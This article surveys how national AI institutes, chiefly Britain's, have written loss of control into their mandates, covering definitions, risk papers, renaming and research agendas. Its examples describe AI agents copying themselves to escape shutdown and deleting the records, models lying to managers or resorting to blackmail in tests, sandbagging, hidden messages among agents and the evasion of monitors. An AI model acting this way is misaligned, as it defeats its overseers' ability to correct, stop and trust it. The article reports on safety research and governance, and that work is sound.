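# Loss of control in the mandates of national AI safety and security institutes

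## What loss of control means and what a national AI institute can do

Loss of control is the possibility that AI systems come to act outside human direction and that people find no way to regain control. Governments weigh it alongside other AI risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud. Britain founded the first national AI institute in November 2023, and several other governments have since set up their own. These institutes test the most capable current models, usually called frontier AI, and advise ministers on the results. Some governments name loss of control in their institute's mandate, while others leave it out, rename it or place it under security. Comparing these mandates requires a fairly precise understanding of the risk, the kind of body an institute is, and the texts that set its task.

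### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides a commonly used definition. In a loss of control scenario, one or more AI systems end up running outside anyone's control, and people have "no clear path to regaining control". Control here means the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. A system can meet this definition without ruling over people. If criminals steal a model and run it for their own ends, the model is dangerous but does not meet the definition, because the criminals still control it.

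In the passive form, people stop exercising real oversight. Decisions may come too fast for them to follow, they may trust the decisions without checking, or a firm may delegate more than it would like because its competitors already have. For example, a housing office might let an AI system rank applications. At first the staff check every ranking, but the rankings are nearly always sensible, so they begin to approve them unread. Some years later, nobody in the office can do the job by hand. One office could still switch its system off and get by, but the worry is that many offices, banks and ministries will become this dependent at the same time.

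In the active form, the system itself undermines control. For example, a company might use an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to keep its website online. A technician schedules the agent for shutdown on Friday. On Thursday, it copies itself to a rented server and deletes the record of having done so. The technician shuts down the original on Friday, but the copy keeps running. A person could also cause this form of loss of control deliberately, by instructing a system to resist all interference, but most research concerns the unintended kind.

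Later texts keep the core of the definition but change which cases it covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the phrase about having no clear path back. Its fuller definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes and adopts, covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so it would include some cases where people do regain control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects rival definitions, some based on failed oversight and some on AI systems that scheme against their overseers. It also argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI system gaining it. The choice of definition affects which incidents count. An agent that escapes for a few hours before engineers find and delete it has undermined human control, but this is not a loss of control under the 2025 definition.

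Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and some give it a modest chance but take it seriously because the worst outcomes include human extinction. There was more agreement about what existing systems could do. The January 2025 report found them incapable of undermining human control, and its February 2026 successor found the same while noting progress in autonomous operation. Both findings predate the models of the second half of 2026.

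### Misalignment and misuse, capability and propensity

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, for instance by having it write code to break into a computer network. Misalignment is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report* accordingly classifies cyberattacks and biological attacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, along with bias and unreliability.

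In a mild case of misalignment, an early chatbot told a philosophy professor it could blackmail and ruin him, though nobody had designed it to do that. Such behaviour can result from poor feedback in training. In one experiment, people with too little time rated a system's summaries of texts, and training on those ratings made the summaries more convincing but less accurate, even to the point of including invented quotations. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the feedback is good. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

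Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Someone who orders a system to ignore all later orders has misused it, and the result is still loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that people could cause loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

Active loss of control requires both capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do without being asked. The 2025 report lists ten capabilities that researchers consider relevant, including deception, persuasion, self-replication, situational awareness and offensive hacking, and adds that no one knows which combination would suffice.

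Capability and propensity require different evaluations, or structured tests of a model. To measure a capability, testers set the model a task, give it tools and see whether it succeeds. To measure a propensity, they create a situation in which misbehaviour is one way to reach a goal, without suggesting it, and count how often the model misbehaves. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes a propensity study in which researchers gave models harmless business goals inside an invented company. Some of the models resorted to blackmail and leaked confidential information. Propensity is harder to measure because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the 2026 edition of the safety report found that models had begun to do so more often.

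Hacking skill is one of the capabilities that could undermine human control of AI, and security services also fear its use by criminals. An institute that tests models for hacking skill because of crime therefore also gathers evidence about loss of control, whatever its official purpose. However, these tests don't show whether a model would hack unprompted.

### What an institute is

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, describes the institutes as state-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI systems before or alongside their release. They also do research, help write technical standards and work with their counterparts abroad. In pre-deployment testing, the developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. The institute's staff test the model and report their findings, and the developer then decides what to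 change and when to release it.

Hardly any AI institute has the powers of a regulator. A medicines regulator, for example, can demand trial data and keep a drug off the market, and a company that ignores it breaks the law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Eleven had an evaluation body, and only one, the European AI Office, could act on what it found. The EU's AI Act lets the Office supervise models already on the market and impose fines. The British institute tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes to them.

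American officials have been explicit about the same limit. In May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the American body as a place where companies could have a model checked, and added "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing frontier models, which is also voluntary. The government had not published it as of the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

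An institute with a worrying result can therefore warn the developer, brief ministers, publish the result, or work on a remedy. This gives it real influence, but that influence depends on goodwill. *Signals in the Noise* points out that the institutes rely on political backing and on the cooperation of the companies they examine, and that this closeness carries a risk of capture, in which an institute comes to share those companies' interests.

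### The layers of a mandate

An institute's mandate is what somebody has officially told it to do, or what it tells the public it is there to do. No single document contains all of it. The relevant texts and activities run roughly from the most binding to the least:

1. A statute, which holds until a legislature changes it. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them against deliberate attack. The British institute has no statute behind it. The government said in January 2025 that it intended to provide one, and a year later Britain still had no law specific to AI.
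2. An executive order, which binds a president's own departments and which the next president can revoke.
3. A ministerial statement, which sets a direction without legal force. A British minister told Parliament in December 2025 that loss of control warrants close attention.
4. A mission statement, often a paragraph on a website. The AI Security Institute in Britain describes its research as work "to understand the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing the risks. That wording singles out no particular danger.
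5. A research agenda, meaning the teams an institute staffs and the work it pays for. Here the British institute is specific. It has one team for control, which designs safeguards against AI systems that try to escape oversight, and another for alignment.
6. The tests that the institute actually runs. They bind nobody, but without them an institute has no measurements of its own.

A risk can appear in one layer and be missing from the next because different people write the layers, for different readers and at different speeds. A legislature may take years over a clause, while a research team can change its plans in the week a new model comes out. Schwab and colleagues looked for official provisions that call for controllability testing, which checks whether people can stop or override a system. They found four, three from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India, but none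 from Britain, even though Britain has a team on the subject.

The American case is similar. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the current mission page from the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), directs the centre to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not mention loss of control. But the words "such as" leave the list open, and the centre has done work that the page does not mention. It has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations and, according to NIST's news pages, issued guidance on preparing for incidents while a model is being trained or tested.

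The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023 acknowledged "unintended issues of control", but this wording did not oblige any of them to test anything. The Government of Canada's page on its institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, describes systems that may "hinder human oversight" without using the term "loss of control".

An institute's name is the weakest evidence of its mandate. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025 to emphasise risks with security implications. The OECD's database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), presents the change as a broader mandate, while *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) presents it as a narrower one and stresses that, without a legislative basis, politicians can alter the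 institute's scope at will. In the United States, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that in September 2026 the president ordered every department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST (2025) gave the American centre's purpose as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems", and the current page has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI".

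### The bodies and their names

| Country | Founded | Names held | Parent department or host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute from February 2025 (UK AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | November 2023 (announced) | US AI Safety Institute (US AISI); Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025; CAISSI from later in 2026 (both "the US centre") | NIST, Department of Commerce |
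| Japan | February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| European Union | May 2024 | European AI Office | European Commission |
| Canada | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
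| France | January 2025 | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security |
| China | February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | None: a network of institutions |

For Japan, Singapore, South Korea and France, the last column gives the host at founding. Schwab and colleagues write that Canada has renamed its institute the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, but Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada still used the old name in its statement of 13 October 2026, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The name they give is close to that of the international network of such institutes, which may have caused the confusion. The US centre is formally part of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News'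 *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Britain treats loss of control as a separate research subject. Until January 2025, the United States listed it among the capabilities that matter for national security. Since June 2025, the US centre's listed priorities have not included it. China presents it as a long-term danger for the state to manage alongside the development of AI. Among South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the European bodies, some name the risk explicitly and others address it under a different heading.

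## The British position, 2023 to 2024: loss of control as a subject for state testing

### From the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Bletchley summit

Britain's original plan, announced in April 2023, provided £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, his technology secretary, wanted Britain to have its own capabilities in these models and businesses and public services to adopt them widely. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, treats safety mainly as a condition of public trust and contains nothing about humans losing control of AI systems.

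The emphasis shifted in June, when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named safety research as a key focus for the months before an international summit in Britain later that year. AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. A ministerial statement to Parliament said the new name acknowledged "its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI".

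The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report the same day. Hogarth gave two examples of danger in it, cyberattacks and biological threats, and did not mention loss of control, but his choice of people suggests that he already had it in mind. The advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a leading researcher in alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), alongside the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. David Krueger, who led a Cambridge research group on alignment, helped plan the research. The taskforce also partnered with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation" before release.

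Seven weeks later the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named the subject explicitly in its second report, announcing that it was working with Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for deceptive behaviour, on "potential loss of human control over AI systems". Loss of human control was also one of four themes for demonstrations at the summit, alongside misuse, societal harm and unpredictable progress. The Taskforce's two senior recruits were Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks), and Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in the social harms of AI. In June Hogarth had found one frontier AI researcher in the department, with three years' experience, and by the end of October he counted 150 years across the team.

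The summit's organisers went further than the taskforce. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a scope paper first published in September, limits the event to two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. It leaves bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing processes, such as those of the OECD and Britain's own work on AI regulation. It defines loss of control loosely, as risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions", and does not specify what such a system would have to do.

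### The October 2023 risk papers

A week before the summit, the government published three papers on risk. One drew on intelligence assessments. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* summarises it as covering how generative AI strengthens hostile actors. The other two papers dealt with loss of control. They relied on published research and consultation with experts, and both carry a notice that they do not state government policy.

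The longer of the two, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), describes two routes to loss of control, which correspond to the passive and active forms. The first is a gradual handover of decisions to AI systems. Once much of the economy depends on these systems, putting people back in charge becomes expensive and perhaps risky. Society could then move in a direction that harms its long-term interests, even if no developer intended it. The paper compares this to climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people recognise it. It also points to flawed systems already in use, such as medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients.

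The second route requires both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person, for instance a terrorist, or somebody who believes that AI ought to succeed humanity. It could also come from a goal that nobody intended, and here the argument has three steps:

1. Researchers have seen many systems in the laboratory pursue unintended goals.
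2. Many such goals would be easier to reach with less human interference.
3. A system that consistently advances its goals might therefore reduce human control without being told to.

The officials found early signs of skill in manipulation and hacking, but no system that could persist, replicate and adapt on its own in computer networks. They judged existing abilities too weak to pose a significant risk and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

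They reported the dispute among experts without settling it. Many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, some argued that the subject distracts from present harms, and many others considered a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility. The notes are less balanced. On the worried side, they cite Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and a 2023 statement on extinction risk whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. On the sceptical side, the section cites only one article, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna in *Scientific American*, which appears twice. Its title is a call to focus on real harms, which is an argument about priorities, and the section names none of the many experts who thought the risk very unlikely.

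The second paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came from the Government Office for Science, which had consulted more than 50 experts. One of its eight categories of future risk is loss of human control and oversight, "with an autonomous model then taking harmful actions". Overreliance on AI systems is a separate category, whereas the discussion paper counts handing over decisions to AI as a form of loss of control. Both risks also appear in a list of three pathways to catastrophe. In the first, a self-improving system pursues its goals in ways that harm people and avoids being switched off. In the second, one company's model comes to run several key systems, which then fail. In the third, people become irreversibly dependent on systems they don't fully understand.

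The Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems. Many of its experts saw few plausible routes to one, because a system would have to gain control over something like weapons or financial systems and then defeat every attempt to stop it. The Office also warned that many of the people who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. Many remote dangers can't be ruled out either, so the finding justifies investigating the risk but gives no estimate of its probability. The wording recurs almost exactly in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the summary of the Bletchley roundtables, where the group on loss of control also agreed that current systems were relatively easy to control.

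The Office for Science also reported that its experts broadly agreed on the most worrying characteristics of AI systems, among them evading shutdown, self-improvement and behaving differently in training than in use. There were no agreed measures for any of these, a gap that mattered for the new institute.

### The command paper of November 2023

Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, and set out its task in a command paper, a document that ministers formally present to Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), numbered CP 960, gives the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research and share information. Early evaluations would probably cover four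 areas:

1. Dual-use capabilities, meaning those that would help malicious people with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, disinformation or weapons.
2. Societal impacts, including bias, manipulation, loss of privacy and effects on democracy.
3. System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack.
4. Loss of control.

The fourth entry describes a risk that human overseers will no longer be "capable of effectively constraining the system's behaviour". The institute was to look for relevant abilities, such as deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. It might also track whether AI systems could help to build more powerful ones. Testers can try to measure each of these in current models, which lets them study a disputed forecast through experiments.

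However, the entry covers only the active form of loss of control. The gradual handover of decisions, which made up half of the discussion paper's account a week earlier, appears neither there nor among the societal impacts. This may be because a laboratory test of a model cannot show whether a ministry has stopped checking the model's work.

It is also unclear whether the assessments would cover propensity. The main text of the command paper promises assessments of "abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control", but the detailed entry mentions only abilities. The omission matters because a model that can deceive its operators is far less worrying if it never does so unprompted.

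The command paper also treated loss of control as something for the institute to detect, and said little about how to prevent it. Its examples of research projects included tools for analysing training data, better evaluations and ways to reduce filter bubbles in personal assistants. None concerned methods for keeping a system under control, although the department expected to add to the list. The institute would not declare any system safe.

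The command paper's definitions placed loss of control under safety. "AI safety" covers harm of every kind, deliberate or accidental, while "AI security" means protecting AI systems from attackers. The department put both in scope, so the definitions had no practical effect until the government renamed the institute in 2025.

### "Most unlikely but extreme"

The UK government's press release of the same day, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, treats the subject quite differently. It promises tests for the whole range of dangers, up to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", that people lose control of AI altogether. The phrase came from *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered at the Royal Society a week earlier. Sunak connected a complete loss of control with superintelligence and said people did not need to lose sleep over it for the moment.

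The two texts are partly about different events. The press release describes a final outcome for all of humanity, while the command paper describes overseers who can no longer restrain a system, which could happen within a single company. Someone could consistently think the first very unlikely and the second worth measuring, because tests would reveal a model's ability to deceive its operators long before any catastrophe.

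The two texts remain hard to reconcile on probability, because the command paper doesn't rank its four priorities by likelihood, while the press release puts loss of control at the unlikely end of the scale. Neither October paper supports a ranking that firm, since both report that experts disagree. Other officials made the risk sound more urgent. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, named misuse and loss of control as the two areas of "biggest potential risk". The chair's statement, the UK government's summary of the event, records that participants found potential harms from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". Yet on launch day Donelan (2023) summarised the institute's mission to a House of Lords committee without mentioning loss of control, though she attached the command paper to her letter,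 *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

An unlikely event can be among the biggest risks if it is bad enough, as Sunak believed. But the command paper attaches no weights or budgets to its four priorities, so the institute's managers had to decide how much effort a very unlikely catastrophe deserved compared with, say, everyday cybercrime.

### The government's case and its critics

In arguing for a state institute, Sunak said that the worst outcomes, however unlikely, would have "incredibly serious" consequences, and that leaders had a duty to act when the developers themselves warned of them. At the time only the developers were testing their models, and they were competing to build the best ones fastest, so he argued that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that the state should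 learn to evaluate the technology before regulating it, because nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet understood. Donelan added in her letter that tests touching on national security need very sensitive knowledge and could have legal consequences for private testers.

The national security argument is strong for biological weapons, where a tester may need secret knowledge to judge how dangerous a model's advice is, but weaker for loss of control. Testers don't need classified information to find out whether a model lies to its manager in a simulated company, and the taskforce itself had gone to non-profits for this kind of work. The argument from independence still applies. Independence gave the institute a real advantage over developers testing their own models, though a limited one, because the institute depended on those developers for access.

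Critics at the time mostly objected to the choice of subject. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that speculative catastrophic risks were getting too much attention compared with harms AI was already causing. At Bletchley, the roundtable on AI in society concluded that existing systems threatened democracy, civil rights and fairness. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that most of the problems applied equally to narrower AI already on sale, and that the government proposed to identify harms without any mechanism to limit them. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, raised a more basic objection in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He said extrapolation was so inexact that its results are "often no better than random", and doubted that thinking about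 long-term risks would achieve much.

The government had two replies. The first was that other bodies dealt with bias and misinformation, while the summit took on what they had neglected. The institute went further and made societal impacts one of its four priorities. The second reply was that testing would change the debate. In her foreword to the command paper, Donelan admitted that some of the risks were "contentious and polarising" and wanted the institute to move discussion towards "the scientific and empirical". In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, Hogarth (2024) used the heading "Effective empiricism" and quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe, who hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field full of "wild speculations".

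This was a fair answer to the charge of crowding out, at least for the institute. It is a weaker answer to Tarassenko's doubt, because a test shows what today's model can do, and any conclusion about a model five years away is still an extrapolation. Regular testing can, however, replace one long extrapolation with many short ones, from each generation of models to the next. The department's hope for an "early warning system" makes most sense if it meant testing of this kind. The department also admitted that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do, so a reassuring result would be weaker evidence than an alarming one.

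### Loss of control becomes "autonomous systems"

In February 2024 the institute published its plan for testing, and the fourth priority had a new name. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed its areas of work as misuse, societal impacts, safeguards and "autonomous systems". It attributed the last of these to the October discussion paper, whose heading had in fact been "Loss of control". The older phrase survived in the text as the reason for the work, but it no longer named the work. The content changed as well:

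| Text | Heading | Handover of decisions included? | Abilities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, discussion paper, October 2023 | Loss of control | Yes | Manipulation; hacking; autonomous replication and adaptation |
| UK government, Office for Science paper, October 2023 | Loss of human control and oversight | As a separate risk | Autonomy; evading shutdown or oversight; cooperating with other AI systems; situational awareness; self-improvement |
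| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, command paper, November 2023 | Loss of control | No | Deceiving operators; replicating; adapting to human intervention; possibly building stronger AI |
| AI Safety Institute, testing plan, February 2024 | Autonomous systems | No | Copying themselves online; persuading or deceiving people; creating more capable AI |

The last row no longer includes adapting to human attempts to intervene. Of the abilities in the command paper, this one is closest to the plain meaning of losing control, since it concerns what a system does when somebody tries to stop it. The institute did not explain the omission. It may have found the ability too hard to test in the agents of the time, which regularly got stuck halfway through a task.

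The plan also describes the demonstrations on loss of control at Bletchley, which partner organisations had helped to prepare. METR, formerly ARC Evals, presented an agent that researchers had told to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research put a model in charge of an invented company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an insider tip while the company seemed close to bankruptcy. The model bought the shares 70% of the time and frequently lied about the tip when its manager asked. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for planted vulnerabilities, and the weaker model missed them about half the time.

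METR's demonstration concerned capability, Apollo's concerned propensity, and Redwood's concerned the quality of oversight. The institute presented them as illustrations of the state of the field and warned that Apollo's single example was not evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in real use. For its own programme, the institute promised detailed tests of two capabilities, autonomous replication and the acceleration of AI development, but it specified no tests of propensity.

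Pre-deployment testing of companies' models had begun by then, and the staff was growing. Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers in his third report. By the fourth, in spring 2024, the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 and had made Leung its chief technology officer. Krueger had returned to academia, and Chowdhury, the expert on social harms, had stepped down as research director. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took over the work on societal impacts. For loss of control, the most telling appointment was Geoffrey Irving as research director. He had led a team on scalable alignment at Google DeepMind and was best known for proposing to align superhuman systems by having them debate each other. Hogarth announced that the institute would soon expand from evaluations into basic safety research.

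## What the 2025 change of name kept and dropped in Britain

On 14 February 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would deal with serious AI risks that have "security implications", a phrase broad enough to include a system that escapes its overseers, though it doesn't make clear whether ministers had such systems in mind. Kyle's use of "security" differed from that in the 2023 command paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which put loss of control under safety. Under that paper's definitions, the institute's new name would have meant a drastic cut to its mandate.

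### Three texts in ten days

The UK government explained the change three times. It published a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, on the day of the speech. On 24 February, Kyle gave Parliament a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), and wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (Kyle, 2025).

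| | UK government, press release, 14 February | Kyle, written statement, 24 February | Kyle, letter to Onwurah, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of risk | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber-attacks; fraud; child sexual abuse | The same | The same |
| Bias and freedom of speech | The institute "will not focus" on them | The team's work "doesn't centre on" them | The institute "will not focus" on them |
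| Who deals with bias instead | No answer | Other programmes in Kyle's department | Other programmes in Kyle's department |
| Relation to earlier work | The work "won't change", but has a "renewed focus" | The name fits priorities the team always had | The name fits what the public expects of such a body |
| New tasks | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office | The same team; a leading role in testing models from any country | The same team; a leading role in testing models from any country |
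| Risks from the models themselves | Absent | Present, with the institute "critical to this mission" | Present, with no role for the institute |

The examples in the first row all involve misuse. Kyle's comment in the press release is also about people who would use AI against British institutions. Anyone who read only that text could reasonably conclude that the institute would now study criminals and hostile states and leave misaligned systems to others.

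The later texts don't support that conclusion. In both, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility that, without human oversight, AI systems could pose risks "from the models themselves", as well as from malicious users. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of this, but that a country putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure could not safely ignore it.

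Kyle did not use the term "loss of control", but he almost certainly meant it. Of the malfunctions in the report he cited, only loss of control fits his condition, the absence of human direction. He had just excluded bias, and an unreliable product can do harm even while people direct it closely.

The passage counts as keeping loss of control in the institute's mandate because it comes from a minister's statement to Parliament. The institute has no statute, so such a statement is about as authoritative as its mandate gets, and in this one Kyle gave the institute a central part in dealing with the risk. But the risk had a weaker position than in 2023, when it was one of four named priorities for testing. By February 2025 it was a possibility to consider, placed among the risks "of tomorrow" near the end of a text about crime and national security.

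Much of the press coverage missed this. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* presented the change as a narrowing that dropped misinformation and the effects of AI on society, although it also reported Kyle's assurance that the work would stay the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* has a similar headline. Reporters who relied on the press release could not have seen the passage about the models themselves, because Kyle published it ten days later, in a written statement and a letter to a committee chair.

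### The working documents of spring 2025

On 11 March, less than four weeks after the speech in Munich, the AI Security Institute openly used the older term "loss of control". *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes large-scale misuse and the possibility that developers could lose control of highly intelligent systems as dangers that were growing faster than the means of dealing with them. The institute was hiring for a safeguards team to counter misuse, and for control and alignment teams to "counter loss of control".

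The institute also explained why the second danger needs its own staff. Safeguards against misuse protect a model from hostile users, and their designers don't expect the model to undermine them. The control team designs and tests measures that should still work if it does. But the institute expected these measures to become unreliable above some level of capability, when human auditors can no longer keep up. It therefore wanted the alignment team to look for ways to train systems that don't need restraining. One of the problems it listed was how to reward a system correctly for work that people cannot judge efficiently. A government concerned only with criminals and spies would have little reason to fund either team.

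The two teams also filled a gap in the original mandate, since the command paper had treated loss of control mainly as something to detect. Sixteen months later the institute said it would expand its work on remedies, both in-house and through grants. The first grant fund under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each, and the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists oversight and control of highly capable systems among the fund's purposes.

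*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published in May, divides the risks into six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute chose them for their potential to cause severe, widespread harm and to threaten national security. The phrase "security implications" had left open whether the institute would still cover autonomous systems, and the agenda settled that question for its research. The institute was already using the heading "autonomous systems" a year before it changed its name.

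The agenda shows that the examples in the February press release revealed little about the institute's work. Child sexual abuse was one of the government's examples and a promised focus of the new criminal misuse team, but in May the institute described it as an emerging area that it was exploring. The press release did not mention autonomous systems, but the institute had a team, a programme of tests and a long list of planned studies on them.

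### The autonomous systems domain

The problem statement for this domain starts from the prospect that models will become able to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Developers would then have to restrict and oversee them, or align them sufficiently with human values, or both. The team therefore asks whether a model has enough control and alignment for the capabilities it possesses, so that it either doesn't attempt to cause a catastrophe or can't. Its method has four steps:

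1. It maps the ways in which control could fail, with techniques from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it.
2. It studies the control measures that developers use or plan to use, and looks for capabilities that would defeat them.
3. It breaks each of these capabilities into smaller ones and builds tests for them, often with simulated websites and networks.
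4. It runs the tests on leading models before and after release.

By May 2025 the team had built 50 tasks on autonomous replication. In one, the model must do a legitimate job while secretly copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a second model monitors for signs of theft.

Much of the planned research concerned loss of control inside AI companies, where AI systems help write code and could gain access to the machines that run new models. The team expected to test whether a system could plant weaknesses in a developer's code without human reviewers noticing. It also wanted to know when particular safeguards would stop working. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning is of little use if the model can reason without writing anything down, and blocking communication between AI agents fails if they can coordinate through hidden messages.

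The institute was particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test, because a model that hides a dangerous ability can delay the response to it. The agenda distinguishes three ways a model might do this: it might misbehave so rarely that a small sample of tests misses it, only after the date when testing would have ended, or only when it sees no sign of a test. The institute planned further evaluations for each.

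It also planned to measure propensity, including tendencies towards self-preservation and getting round controls. The 2024 testing plan had left out both propensity and resistance to human intervention, which returned under the new name.

The institute also partly restored the passive form of loss of control, which the command paper had left out. In its societal resilience work, new in 2025, it planned to use interviews, case studies and observation to track widespread overreliance on AI and the risks of building AI into critical infrastructure. In a study of human influence, people and chatbots played a game in which a detective must find out whether another player is lying about their gender. The institute considered such skill at manipulation a critical step in the events that lead to loss of control.

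The agenda set out what the institute intended to do at the time, and the institute said it could change. Even so, the plan covers loss of control more fully than the founding document did.

### Bias, defence and the claim that the work "won't change"

Kyle's assurance fits bias much less well. The command paper had included bias under societal impacts, one of the institute's first four priorities. In the press release and the letter, the government said the institute "will not focus" on it, which sounds like a decision. In the statement to Parliament, Kyle described the same exclusion as what the team had always done. That agrees better with "won't change", but not with the command paper. None of the three texts describes any work on bias, so it is harder to establish how much the institute gave up in practice. Excluding freedom of speech was a smaller concession, since it had not been among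 the command paper's examples.

Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for discrimination. Supporting remedies is useful, but it does not replace a state body that tests the leading models for bias. The government broke up the department in July 2026, and its fact sheet on the changes mentions neither programme.

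The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that the harm was continuing, for example through AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee credited the government with important steps on some risks, especially those to national security, but found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. It did not blame the change of name, and most of its examples involve systems already in everyday use, which the institute was never likely to examine. But the change weakened the government's answer to its 2023 critics, which was that the institute would study present harms as well as catastrophes.

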